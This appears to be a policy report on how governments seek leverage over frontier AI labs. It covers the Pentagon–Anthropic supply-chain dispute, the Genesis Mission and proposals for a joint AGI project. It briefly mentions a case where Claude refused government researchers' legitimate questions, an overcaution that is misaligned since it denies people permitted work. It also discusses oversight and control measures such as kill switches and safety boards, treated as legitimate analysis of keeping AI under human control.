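Anthropic had reason to overstate these losses, and a court order soon blocked the restrictions, so their full size was never known. But even a loss of $2 billion would have been ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement, so the government's strongest financial leverage came from its influence over what other companies bought.

#### Chips, power, permits and legal exposure

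The Cairo Review points out that the labs need government support for chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets. New clusters of AI data centers can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in some places, according to the Hamiltonian Journal. An administration could influence two labs more by speeding up permits for one and leaving the other in the queue than by giving either a $200 million contract. Legal exposure gives the government similar influence. The export order of June 2026 deprived Anthropic of the use of its best products without changing any contract.

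This dependence differs from Lockheed's because a defense contract states what each side owes. A lab that needs a permit has no such agreement, so officials could ask for almost anything in return, and could ask it of one lab but not its competitors. But their power is limited, because state regulators oversee much of the electricity system and a lab can sue if officials punish it unlawfully.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

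The dispute over Claude is the best available test of whether a lab has to accept its military customer's requirements.

#### The two limits on use

Anthropic's policy for national security customers allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude and had no technical means to enforce the policy.

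The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars or limits a supplier's use in defense work. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act and compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

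The first threat implied that Claude was too risky for the military to use, while the second implied that the military could not do without it. Both could be true, because an essential supplier can be unreliable, but it would be strange to force a company to supply software that you expect it to sabotage. Hegseth chose the designation, so the courts never had to decide whether a law about production priorities can override a supplier's terms of use.

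#### The designation

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that would have forced Amazon to choose between the Pentagon and a lab in which it had invested billions.

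The formal determination came on 3 March, under two laws. It rested largely on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating with Amodei. The morning after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer nevertheless told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Agencies with no role in warfare, including the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had already begun to cut off access. By early April, the Pentagon had also canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

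#### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August.

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the law concerns covert attacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms does not fit the definition. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He had to show that milder measures were not reasonably available, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered them.

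Much of the ruling deals with what Anthropic could technically do to Claude once it is deployed. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic replied that a deployed model does not change, that a new version must replace the old one completely, and that the department and its cloud providers test each version before using it. The government offered no evidence to rebut this and stopped relying on Michael's claim, leaving only its argument that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

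Lin found that officials had lost that trust mainly because Anthropic criticized them in public. She found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech and violated Anthropic's right to notice and a chance to respond. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. But Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she wrote that it could still choose another vendor.

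#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gave the government more latitude because it covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. In April, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. The panel weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the panel upheld the exclusion 2–1.

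Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. As The National Law Review explains, he reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks. It did not matter that Anthropic had no access to the model after deployment. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defense system that relied on Claude might not respond when the military needed it (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

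This is a better argument than the one about remote sabotage. The buyer of a missile can check its parts against a specification, but a model's tendency to refuse requests comes from its training, and tests can only sample the situations in which it might refuse. A lab that controls training therefore has some influence over how customers use the model, even after it has handed over a copy and can no longer monitor them.

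The evidence that Anthropic had used this influence against the military was thin. The majority relied on two incidents, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In the first, Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. According to the California ruling, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the second, Anthropic allegedly claimed that a planned military operation would violate its terms. The California record contains only an unnamed executive's question to a software vendor, followed by Amodei's assurance to the department that Anthropic had no objection.

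The two courts read similar facts differently partly because the majority in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favor. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority also found that the department had failed to follow the procedures required before an exclusion, but called the error harmless.

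The rulings are compatible on what the two statutes mean, since only one of them requires an adversary. They are harder to reconcile on motive, because Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded it for refusing a contract term. But Lin was also judging the president's order and Hegseth's attempted boycott, which went much further than the exclusion the appeals court considered, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

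Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the 2018 law to address threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicated a narrower purpose.

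#### The position after the rulings

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's permanent injunction still applies to the wider ban under section 3252 and the related actions of other agencies. According to Mondaq, even within defense work, contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But a company that sells to both the military and private customers may find it simpler to avoid Claude altogether. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for everyone who relies on the model.

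On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

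Two days later, the court still had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but a divided panel and a broad reading of the statute make the prediction plausible.

Neither side had softened by 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Michael said on CNBC that day that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply-chain activities.

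### Who should set the terms of use

The Pentagon bases its case on democratic accountability. It argues that a vendor should not be able to forbid lawful uses, because voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, while no one elected Anthropic's executives. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a narrower version of this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that the military cannot depend on a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

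Anthropic's limits could also delay the military, but only if it wanted to do one of the two prohibited things. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander under attack could not wait for the company to answer. Anthropic says it never tried to restrict use case by case.

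The California court recorded only two limits on military use, but Michael's comments on CNBC in November suggest a much wider disagreement. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. If he was right about the terms, the Pentagon's practical case is considerably stronger, because most of its contractors do that kind of work.

Anthropic's case rests on two arguments. The first is that Claude is not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that Anthropic, as its developer, knows best how it fails. Any manufacturer can warn a customer about a product's limits, and the military has good reason to listen. But this argument weakens as models improve, so it cannot support a permanent ban on autonomous weapons.

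The second argument, which Amodei made to the department, is that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about Americans and then use a model to combine them at a scale lawmakers never considered. The "all lawful uses" clause would permit this until Congress changed the law. That is a serious objection to the clause, but it is a political judgment about what the law should be, and expertise in AI does not give a company special authority to make it.

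Both sides accepted that they could stop working together. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose one. If the state can respond to a refusal only by switching suppliers, a lab as rich as Anthropic keeps real control over its terms of use. But if the state can also make other companies stop using the lab's products, it begins to gain control over those terms without any contract. The ruling in Washington allows the state to do this, but only for defense work.

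### Two versions of the forecast

The forecast that labs will become true prime contractors has little support so far. Anthropic gets nearly all of its revenue from commercial customers and developed its models with private money, and its military products often reached the Pentagon inside another company's system. It also rejected a requirement that its buyer considered essential, but its public offering succeeded. OpenAI accepted a Pentagon agreement, but it reported annualized revenue of $50 billion, so a contract the size of Anthropic's would not make it dependent on the Pentagon either.

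To change this, the government would probably have to pay for a large share of frontier training. It would then have a claim to rights in the resulting models and could set requirements from the start. The cost is a serious obstacle. Anthropic's computing commitments total roughly $800 billion over several years, which is close to the Pentagon's annual spending.

A second version of the forecast expects the labs to remain commercial firms with a defense division. This version fits 2026 much better than the first. Microsoft already works this way. It shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google and Oracle, but its total revenue was more than $280 billion in its 2025 financial year. It runs separate systems for classified work while the rest of the company serves ordinary customers.

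Microsoft also enforced its terms of use against a military in September 2025, when it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The case shows that a large commercial supplier can keep control over its terms of use when it sells to a military. Microsoft might not act as freely against the Pentagon, though, because the US government is a far more important customer and has power over the company at home.

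SpaceX is closer to a true prime. It won about $5.9 billion in Space Force launch contracts in April 2025, but most of its revenue comes from Starlink, its satellite internet business. In 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. The Pentagon has since bought Starshield, a government version of the service, under a separate contract. A military that dislikes a company's commercial terms can pay for a separate product with different terms. Claude Gov was a similar product, but Anthropic applied its two limits to that as well.

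SpaceX also owns xAI, so one frontier lab already belongs to a prime contractor, although this ownership does not make xAI's research military. Both versions of the forecast can therefore be partly true of one company, depending on whether a forecaster looks at the lab or its parent.

The second version leaves open who will win disputes over terms of use. That depends heavily on how easily the military can replace a lab. In February 2026, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI within hours, which gave it far more bargaining power than its 0.3% share of Anthropic's revenue would suggest. If one lab moved well ahead of its competitors near AGI, the Pentagon would lose some or all of that power. The government's treatment of Mythos already suggests this. In April, while the Pentagon was defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together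 on the new model. A month later, Michael himself called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

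## Public–private consortia at national laboratories and federal sites

Unlike a defense contract, which leaves a lab outside the government, a consortium would bring competing labs and government officials into one organization, so officials could influence a model before training began. But the consortia that exist in 2026 give officials much less power than the ones some writers on AGI have proposed.

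### Three forms of consortium

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the state owns and funds the site, while a university or company employs the staff and runs it under contract. The Manhattan Project worked this way. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated Hanford's plutonium reactors for its costs plus one dollar. Sixteen of the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories are still GOCOs. The department sets their missions and can hire a new operator when a contract expires. If a GOCO trained a frontier model on its own computers, the state would own the machines that held the weights.

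A membership consortium is much looser. Companies, universities and agencies sign an agreement, send people to working groups and contribute money or equipment, but they keep their own property and can leave. Fourteen American chipmakers formed one called SEMATECH in 1987, when they were losing market share to Japanese competitors. The Pentagon paid about half of SEMATECH's annual budget of roughly $200 million.

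Congress can also charter a company by statute. Private investors own the shares, but the law defines the company's purpose and can let the president choose some of its directors.

| Form | Owner of the facilities | Officials' main source of influence | Likely holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOCO laboratory | The state | Budget, mission and choice of operator | The state |
| Membership consortium | Each member | Grants and the agenda of working groups | The member that trained the model |
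| Chartered company | The company | Board seats and powers written into the charter | The company |

### Comsat and its presidential directors

The best American example of a chartered company is the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, a month after AT&T's Telstar satellite relayed live television across the Atlantic. Some senators wanted public ownership because taxpayers had paid for much of the underlying technology and because they feared AT&T would dominate the business. The act was a compromise that authorized a profit-making company and stated that it would not be a government agency.

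Comsat had fifteen directors. The president appointed three with the Senate's consent, telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. No telephone or telegraph company could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T could not choose all six of the industry's directors, even though it bought about 29% of the shares.

The three directors appointed by the president voted on the same matters as the rest of Comsat's board, including budgets, major contracts and the choice of executives. They had no veto, and the act did not require them to follow the president's instructions. Their seats were probably more useful for learning Comsat's plans than for blocking them. Most of the government's power over Comsat came from outside the board. The Federal Communications Commission regulated Comsat's charges and had to approve any shares the company issued after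 the first sale. The State Department advised Comsat on foreign negotiations, and NASA launched the company's satellites for a fee.

Comsat also represented the United States in Intelsat, the international satellite organization that Western countries founded in 1964, and managed its system. Comsat began with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from partners holding at least another 12.5%. To keep its partners in the system, the United States gave up some formal control under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. The agreement capped any member's share of the votes at 40%, and Comsat lost the manager's role by the end of the decade.

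Private satellites and undersea fiber-optic cables later removed much of the reason for a special company. Lockheed Martin bought 49% of Comsat in 1999. Congress lifted the remaining ownership limits in 2000, and Lockheed bought the rest that August.

Comsat shows that a private company can operate for decades with a minority of government-appointed directors. It is a weaker precedent for merging the frontier labs, because Congress created Comsat before commercial satellite communications had become an industry and did not have to persuade the shareholders of existing companies to give up a fast-growing business.

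### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest existing thing to a national AI consortium. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership", according to Tech Policy Press, while Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying it out. The administration compared its scale to that of the Manhattan Project.

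The mission's official goal is to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade. The Institute for Law & AI describes a planned platform that would connect federal supercomputers, datasets, automated laboratories and scientific foundation models (large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks).

#### Members and money

The Department of Energy set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026. It had about 40 member organizations in July and about 70 by late November, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. In October, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and that Google and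 Anthropic also contributed.

Anthropic's contribution came 13 days after the appeals court in Washington upheld its exclusion from Pentagon systems. The Pentagon is also part of the wider mission and was on track to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion the following year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, praised the collaboration at the July summit. A lab can evidently partner with one department while another calls it a supply-chain risk.

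| Source | Amount | Form and status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Commitments that include research awards, datasets and facilities |
| Industry partners | $2.5 billion | Pledges of computing power, access to models and other services |
| White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress rejected it |
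| Senate draft for Genesis work at the Energy Department | Up to $467.8 million | Not yet law |

The $5 billion comes from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the mission, told FedScoop that limited funding was holding it back. In another interview, described in Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), he disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to Genesis.

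These sums are small beside the labs' own spending. The Senate's figure is less than 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's $200 million pledge matches the maximum value of its 2025 Pentagon agreement, but this time OpenAI is providing the resources. The government therefore gains little financial leverage over OpenAI, which could stop contributing without losing any revenue from the consortium.

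#### Who decides

The Department of Energy describes the consortium as a "single, coordinated access point" to its members and their resources. The nonprofit RTI International administers it through an innovation hub called TechWerx. Members run working groups on subjects such as AI model development, data standards and robotics. They can then negotiate separate agreements for particular projects, but membership does not put a government official on any company's board.

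Officials have more power over the projects they pay for. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) proposes that the department pay only after it accepts a milestone, and that it decide after six months whether a project should continue. The department could exclude people or limit access to data if it found a foreign security risk, and the recipient could not appeal its decision. Foreign organizations would need a waiver to take part.

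These powers are substantial, but they apply only to the project. For example, an official who rejects a milestone in an OpenAI-backed fusion study gains no say over OpenAI's next general-purpose model.

The sample agreement mentions the "development and deployment of self-improving AI models" in the context of tools for energy, science and national security, although the phrase alone sounds close to frontier research. The department could presumably finance a larger general-purpose model under similar terms, but the projects it has chosen so far are much narrower.

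#### Results after a year

The Genesis Mission had attracted more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects by November, Gil said at an event described in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The 297 include eighteen awards that the Department of Energy announced in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 awards, according to Wilkinson.

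Twelve of those eighteen were larger, second-phase awards worth $159 million in total, averaging about $13 million. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists the projects. For example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will simulate a fusion device, researchers in San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures, and Fermilab will try to cut the design time for specialized chips from months to minutes. None of the twelve is meant to train a frontier general-purpose model.

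Most of this is evidence that the government can organize partnerships quickly. FedScoop reports that teams have also prepared hundreds of scientific datasets for use with AI. It is too early to know whether Genesis will raise scientific productivity, and the awards provide little evidence about whether the same officials could manage a project to build AGI.

### Federal land for private data centers

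The government also offers land to companies that want to build AI data centers. In July 2025, the Energy Department selected four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah in Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which once made material for nuclear weapons. The sites have plenty of land, and the department hoped developers could also build power plants there.

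The July announcement named no tenants for the four sites. The department then invited developers to compete for long-term leases. The developer would pay to build and run the data center and would arrange its own grid connection. The department's selection of a site did not commit any company to build there, and a winning bidder would still have to negotiate a lease and raise the money.

A tenant could use such a data center to train a frontier model, but federal ownership of the land would not automatically give officials a say in what the tenant trained or released. They would need to write that power into the lease. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, which sought sites specifically for frontier AI, had moved toward such conditions by calling for security measures and evaluations of the national security implications of models developed there. Trump revoked it in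 July 2025, the day before the department announced its four sites.

The Energy Department's computing partnerships are closer to a real consortium. In October 2025, the department announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge. Reuters reported that the department would host the machines, the companies would provide the equipment and capital, and both sides would share the computing power. The department also announced a machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory.

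A machine of that size could train a large model. But Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who favors a public–private project, estimates that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would need the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia's older H100 chips. Even if each Blackwell chip matches two or three H100s, the Argonne machine would provide only a few percent of that.

### Proposals for a joint AGI project

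Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI and chip companies. His model is the Joint Strike Fighter program, which produced the F-35. Lockheed Martin led the work, while allied governments shared the costs and gained different levels of access according to their contributions. Belfield acknowledges that the program also became notorious for delays and overruns.

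He compares private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied project ranks first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility with other countries and resistance to misuse. It ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments and do not show how far apart the options are. If the allies and companies cannot agree to begin, low feasibility could outweigh every advantage.

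#### Who would make the decisions

Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and the other participants to have only a right to be informed or consulted. Their real power would be the threat to leave. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, so its objections would be hard to ignore. He argues that this would make reckless decisions less likely than in a secret national project. That seems plausible early on, when the project still needs new chips from its partners, but the threat would weaken once the project had a decisive lead.

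Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give allies more formal power. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its proposal borrows heavily from Intelsat. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries important to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

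The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The plan reserves 10% for countries in good standing and leaves 23% for new members to buy. Companies could invest but not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which lab to hire and when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

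If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders would have 67%, barely enough for a major decision. The United States could block such a decision but not pass one alone. If even one other founder refused, the United States would probably need votes from countries outside the founding group. This is a much stronger check than three presidential directors on a board of fifteen, and it gives Washington a good reason to reject the plan.

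*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a purely American project under direct government control, but takes no position on whether the government should create one. Its main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would be binding under an act of Congress. The project's researchers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that a model was safe before they began a large training run, used the model internally or gave it access to more systems.

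Junior researchers could stop a training run immediately if they saw an imminent danger, but would need approval from increasingly senior people to keep it stopped. The president could also order a halt. The board would have authority over technical safety but not over strategic decisions about how to use the model. It could therefore block a model that might escape human control, but would be less able to stop a president from misusing one that worked as intended. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the danger of concentrated power outside the scope of her paper.

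#### What would happen to the existing labs

Belfield's partnership would begin with a pilot. Governments would agree in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips, then build a cluster and train one frontier model. Participants could use the model through a central service, or licensed organizations in each country could receive the weights and adapt them. If the pilot succeeded, the partnership would build larger clusters and then absorb the remaining private and national projects. Later, it might reach monitoring agreements with adversaries.

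Absorbing the other projects would be much harder than running the pilot. Belfield suggests that chipmakers might give the partnership priority when selling their best chips, or eventually sell them only to the partnership. A lab could then formally stay outside but would struggle to train a competitive model. The consortium, though voluntary, would at that point have one of the main powers of a state project.

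Forethought's more explicit plan would have members ban training runs above a set amount of computation unless the international project approved them. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would own the resulting models. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, read literally, might let the US government achieve a similar effect by monopolizing the necessary chips, though she notes that lawyers dispute this.

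Belfield's financial case for a partnership has weakened. He expected frontier clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which could force even the largest companies to bet everything on one project. Yet Anthropic alone has since made computing commitments on that scale without a government partner. Private investors may still balk at the next increase in costs, but so far they have provided much more money than Congress has offered Genesis.

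#### Security

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Jeremie and Edouard Harris examine what a national project would need to succeed. They argue that existing labs and data centers are badly exposed to Chinese espionage and sabotage. In one example, an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for months. They conclude that the government would have to build security into new facilities from the start, because adding it later would leave too many weaknesses. They also want checks on the people who would command a superintelligent system.

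Their security argument supports much stronger protection, but does not by itself show that the labs must merge, because federal agencies could impose the same building standards on several companies. A single project would make it easier to concentrate guards and expertise, but would also give China one enormously valuable target.

Belfield writes that under strict security, researchers might work in windowless rooms without personal devices and need permission to travel to conferences. Investigators would ask about their finances, relationships and drug use. Many would need citizenship, which could exclude some of the people who built the current models. Forethought's plan would also divide the encrypted weights among the founding members, so that no single government could run them alone, and give the leadership of every founder access to a kill switch for the data centers. Forethought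 acknowledges that the US government might not accept this.

### One Western project or several

These plans mostly assume that pooling work would make AGI safer or more secure. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question this assumption in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They conclude that the effects are very uncertain, but that one project is probably worse than several because it would concentrate too much power.

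#### Racing

Merging the Western labs would remove much of the pressure to release models before a competitor does, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson think good regulation could also reduce some of that pressure. Competition also has benefits, since companies may examine each other's systems for flaws and publish safety research to look more responsible.

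The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. An American project that combined the labs' computing power might advance faster and build a larger lead, which it could use to slow down when the technology became most dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own labs. The American project would also be more bureaucratic, and if officials had created it to beat China, they might find it politically difficult to pause even with a comfortable lead.

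#### Stolen weights

A central project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it might also attract earlier and more determined attacks. If it became larger than the separate projects combined, it could have more employees and buildings for spies to gain access through.

Hadshar and Davidson think that if development were centralized, the weights would be harder to steal but adversaries would try harder to steal them. Centralizing would therefore be more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources and motivation to mount a serious attack.

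#### Concentration of power

Their main objection is that, if the project succeeded, a small group could use privileged access to advanced AI to take permanent control of the country. Having a single organization would make this easier because no Western competitor would have the expertise to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. The government would also probably be more closely involved in it than in any one of several labs.

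Designers could reduce this danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and by limiting the project's right to lobby or make money. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company shares its technology with customers because it needs revenue to compete, but a monopoly might share it only because a policy requires it to. Once the project had enormous power, its leaders might ignore that policy.

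This is a strong argument against relying on internal rules alone. It is weaker against a project whose chips and weights are spread across several countries, because its leaders would face physical as well as legal obstacles. The Forethought note on an international project tentatively reaches the opposite conclusion for this reason. It argues that countries would demand checks on each other, and that a coalition with a temporary monopoly could slow development at a crucial moment. Its author later became more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

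#### Objections to their conclusion

Aschenbrenner's argument about espionage is the most direct challenge. If only a government facility can keep model weights from China, having several private labs would be too dangerous even if they checked each other's power well. Hadshar and Davidson reply that Washington could supply or require strong security at more than one lab, but they admit they are not security experts and could be wrong about this.

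They acknowledge other weaknesses in their argument. Regulation might fail to control competition between labs, especially since regulators have little experience in the field. China might lack the chips to respond to an American merger, in which case the United States would gain a larger lead. Their conclusion also depends on how they weigh the danger of concentrated power against the danger of AI escaping human control. They put the risk of catastrophe from the latter below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. Someone with a much higher estimate might accept more concentration of power, but only if a merger made such a catastrophe less likely.

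Hadshar and Davidson dispute the claim that centralization is inevitable and the debate therefore pointless. They expect rising costs to reduce the number of projects, but the market could support two if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of building it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both since raised enormous sums, which fits this view reasonably well. The defense agreements with several labs also show that the government can be involved without a merger.

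### Where a consortium could break down

#### Secrets and competition law

The labs would have to share the knowledge that gives each its advantage. SEMATECH's members were reluctant to reveal their best manufacturing processes, so the consortium turned toward improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. AI labs could cooperate more easily on security and dangerous-capability tests than on training methods. Companies in Genesis largely avoid sharing such knowledge because they can contribute chips and finished models without explaining how they made them.

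Competition law would make a full merger harder still. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 partly protects joint research by requiring courts to weigh its benefits against the harm to competition, and by reducing damages for partners who notify the government. The Defense Production Act provides an antitrust defense for certain voluntary agreements that the government approves. These laws might cover shared research on security, but a promise by every leading lab to stop training models outside the consortium would restrict competition much more and would probably need a new law.

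#### Pay

The ordinary federal pay scale topped out at about $195,000 in 2025. A contractor that runs a government-owned laboratory can pay more because its staff are not civil servants, but federal rules limit the salary it can charge to the government. That year, press reports described offers to individual AI researchers worth more than $100 million. Those offers were partly in shares, which such a laboratory cannot offer.

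A chartered company could compete better for researchers because it can issue stock. But generous stock awards would give them a reason to favor fast commercial growth, which is one of the pressures a public project is supposed to reduce. The Manhattan Project recruited many scientists who wanted to defeat Nazi Germany. Officials could make a similar appeal about China, although many leading researchers are foreign citizens and might not qualify for security clearance.

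#### Who owns the result

Investors would want to know who could sell the finished model. Comsat's shareholders owned the company, and Intelsat's members owned its satellites in proportion to their investment. Forethought would have the project own the models and investors share the profits. Belfield expects companies to demand clear rights to profit before they join, since much of their market value depends on AI.

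The Genesis agreements settle this question only for small projects. Teams usually keep ownership of their inventions and the government receives rights to use them, according to MeriTalk. The sample agreement offers two sets of patent terms and, separately, a choice between "open" and "proprietary" data rights. For a frontier model, the data terms would probably matter more than the patent terms, because a lab protects its weights mainly by keeping them secret. The government would gain little from the right to use an invention if the company still held the only copy of the model.

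## Government shareholdings and board seats

A government can also gain a role in a lab by buying or accepting its shares. In 2026, President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI's Sam Altman each supported some version of this, though with quite different aims.

### Income, votes and vetoes

Shares can give a state income, votes or vetoes. Income comes from dividends and from selling the shares at a profit. Votes let the state help elect directors and approve mergers. A veto lets it block certain decisions, however little of the company it owns. A share with such a veto is called a golden share, and it may also carry the right to appoint a director. The rest of the board can outvote a single appointee, just as Comsat's other directors could outvote the ones the president appointed.

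#### The Intel stake

In August 2025, the US government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The price of $20.47 a share was below the market price. The government gets no board seat or right to inside information (Intel, 2025).

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the Commerce Department must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against anything the board does not recommend. It can vote as it likes only on breaches of the agreement, actions that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government, and actions that would stop Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal. The government's votes therefore usually strengthen Intel's management against other shareholders.

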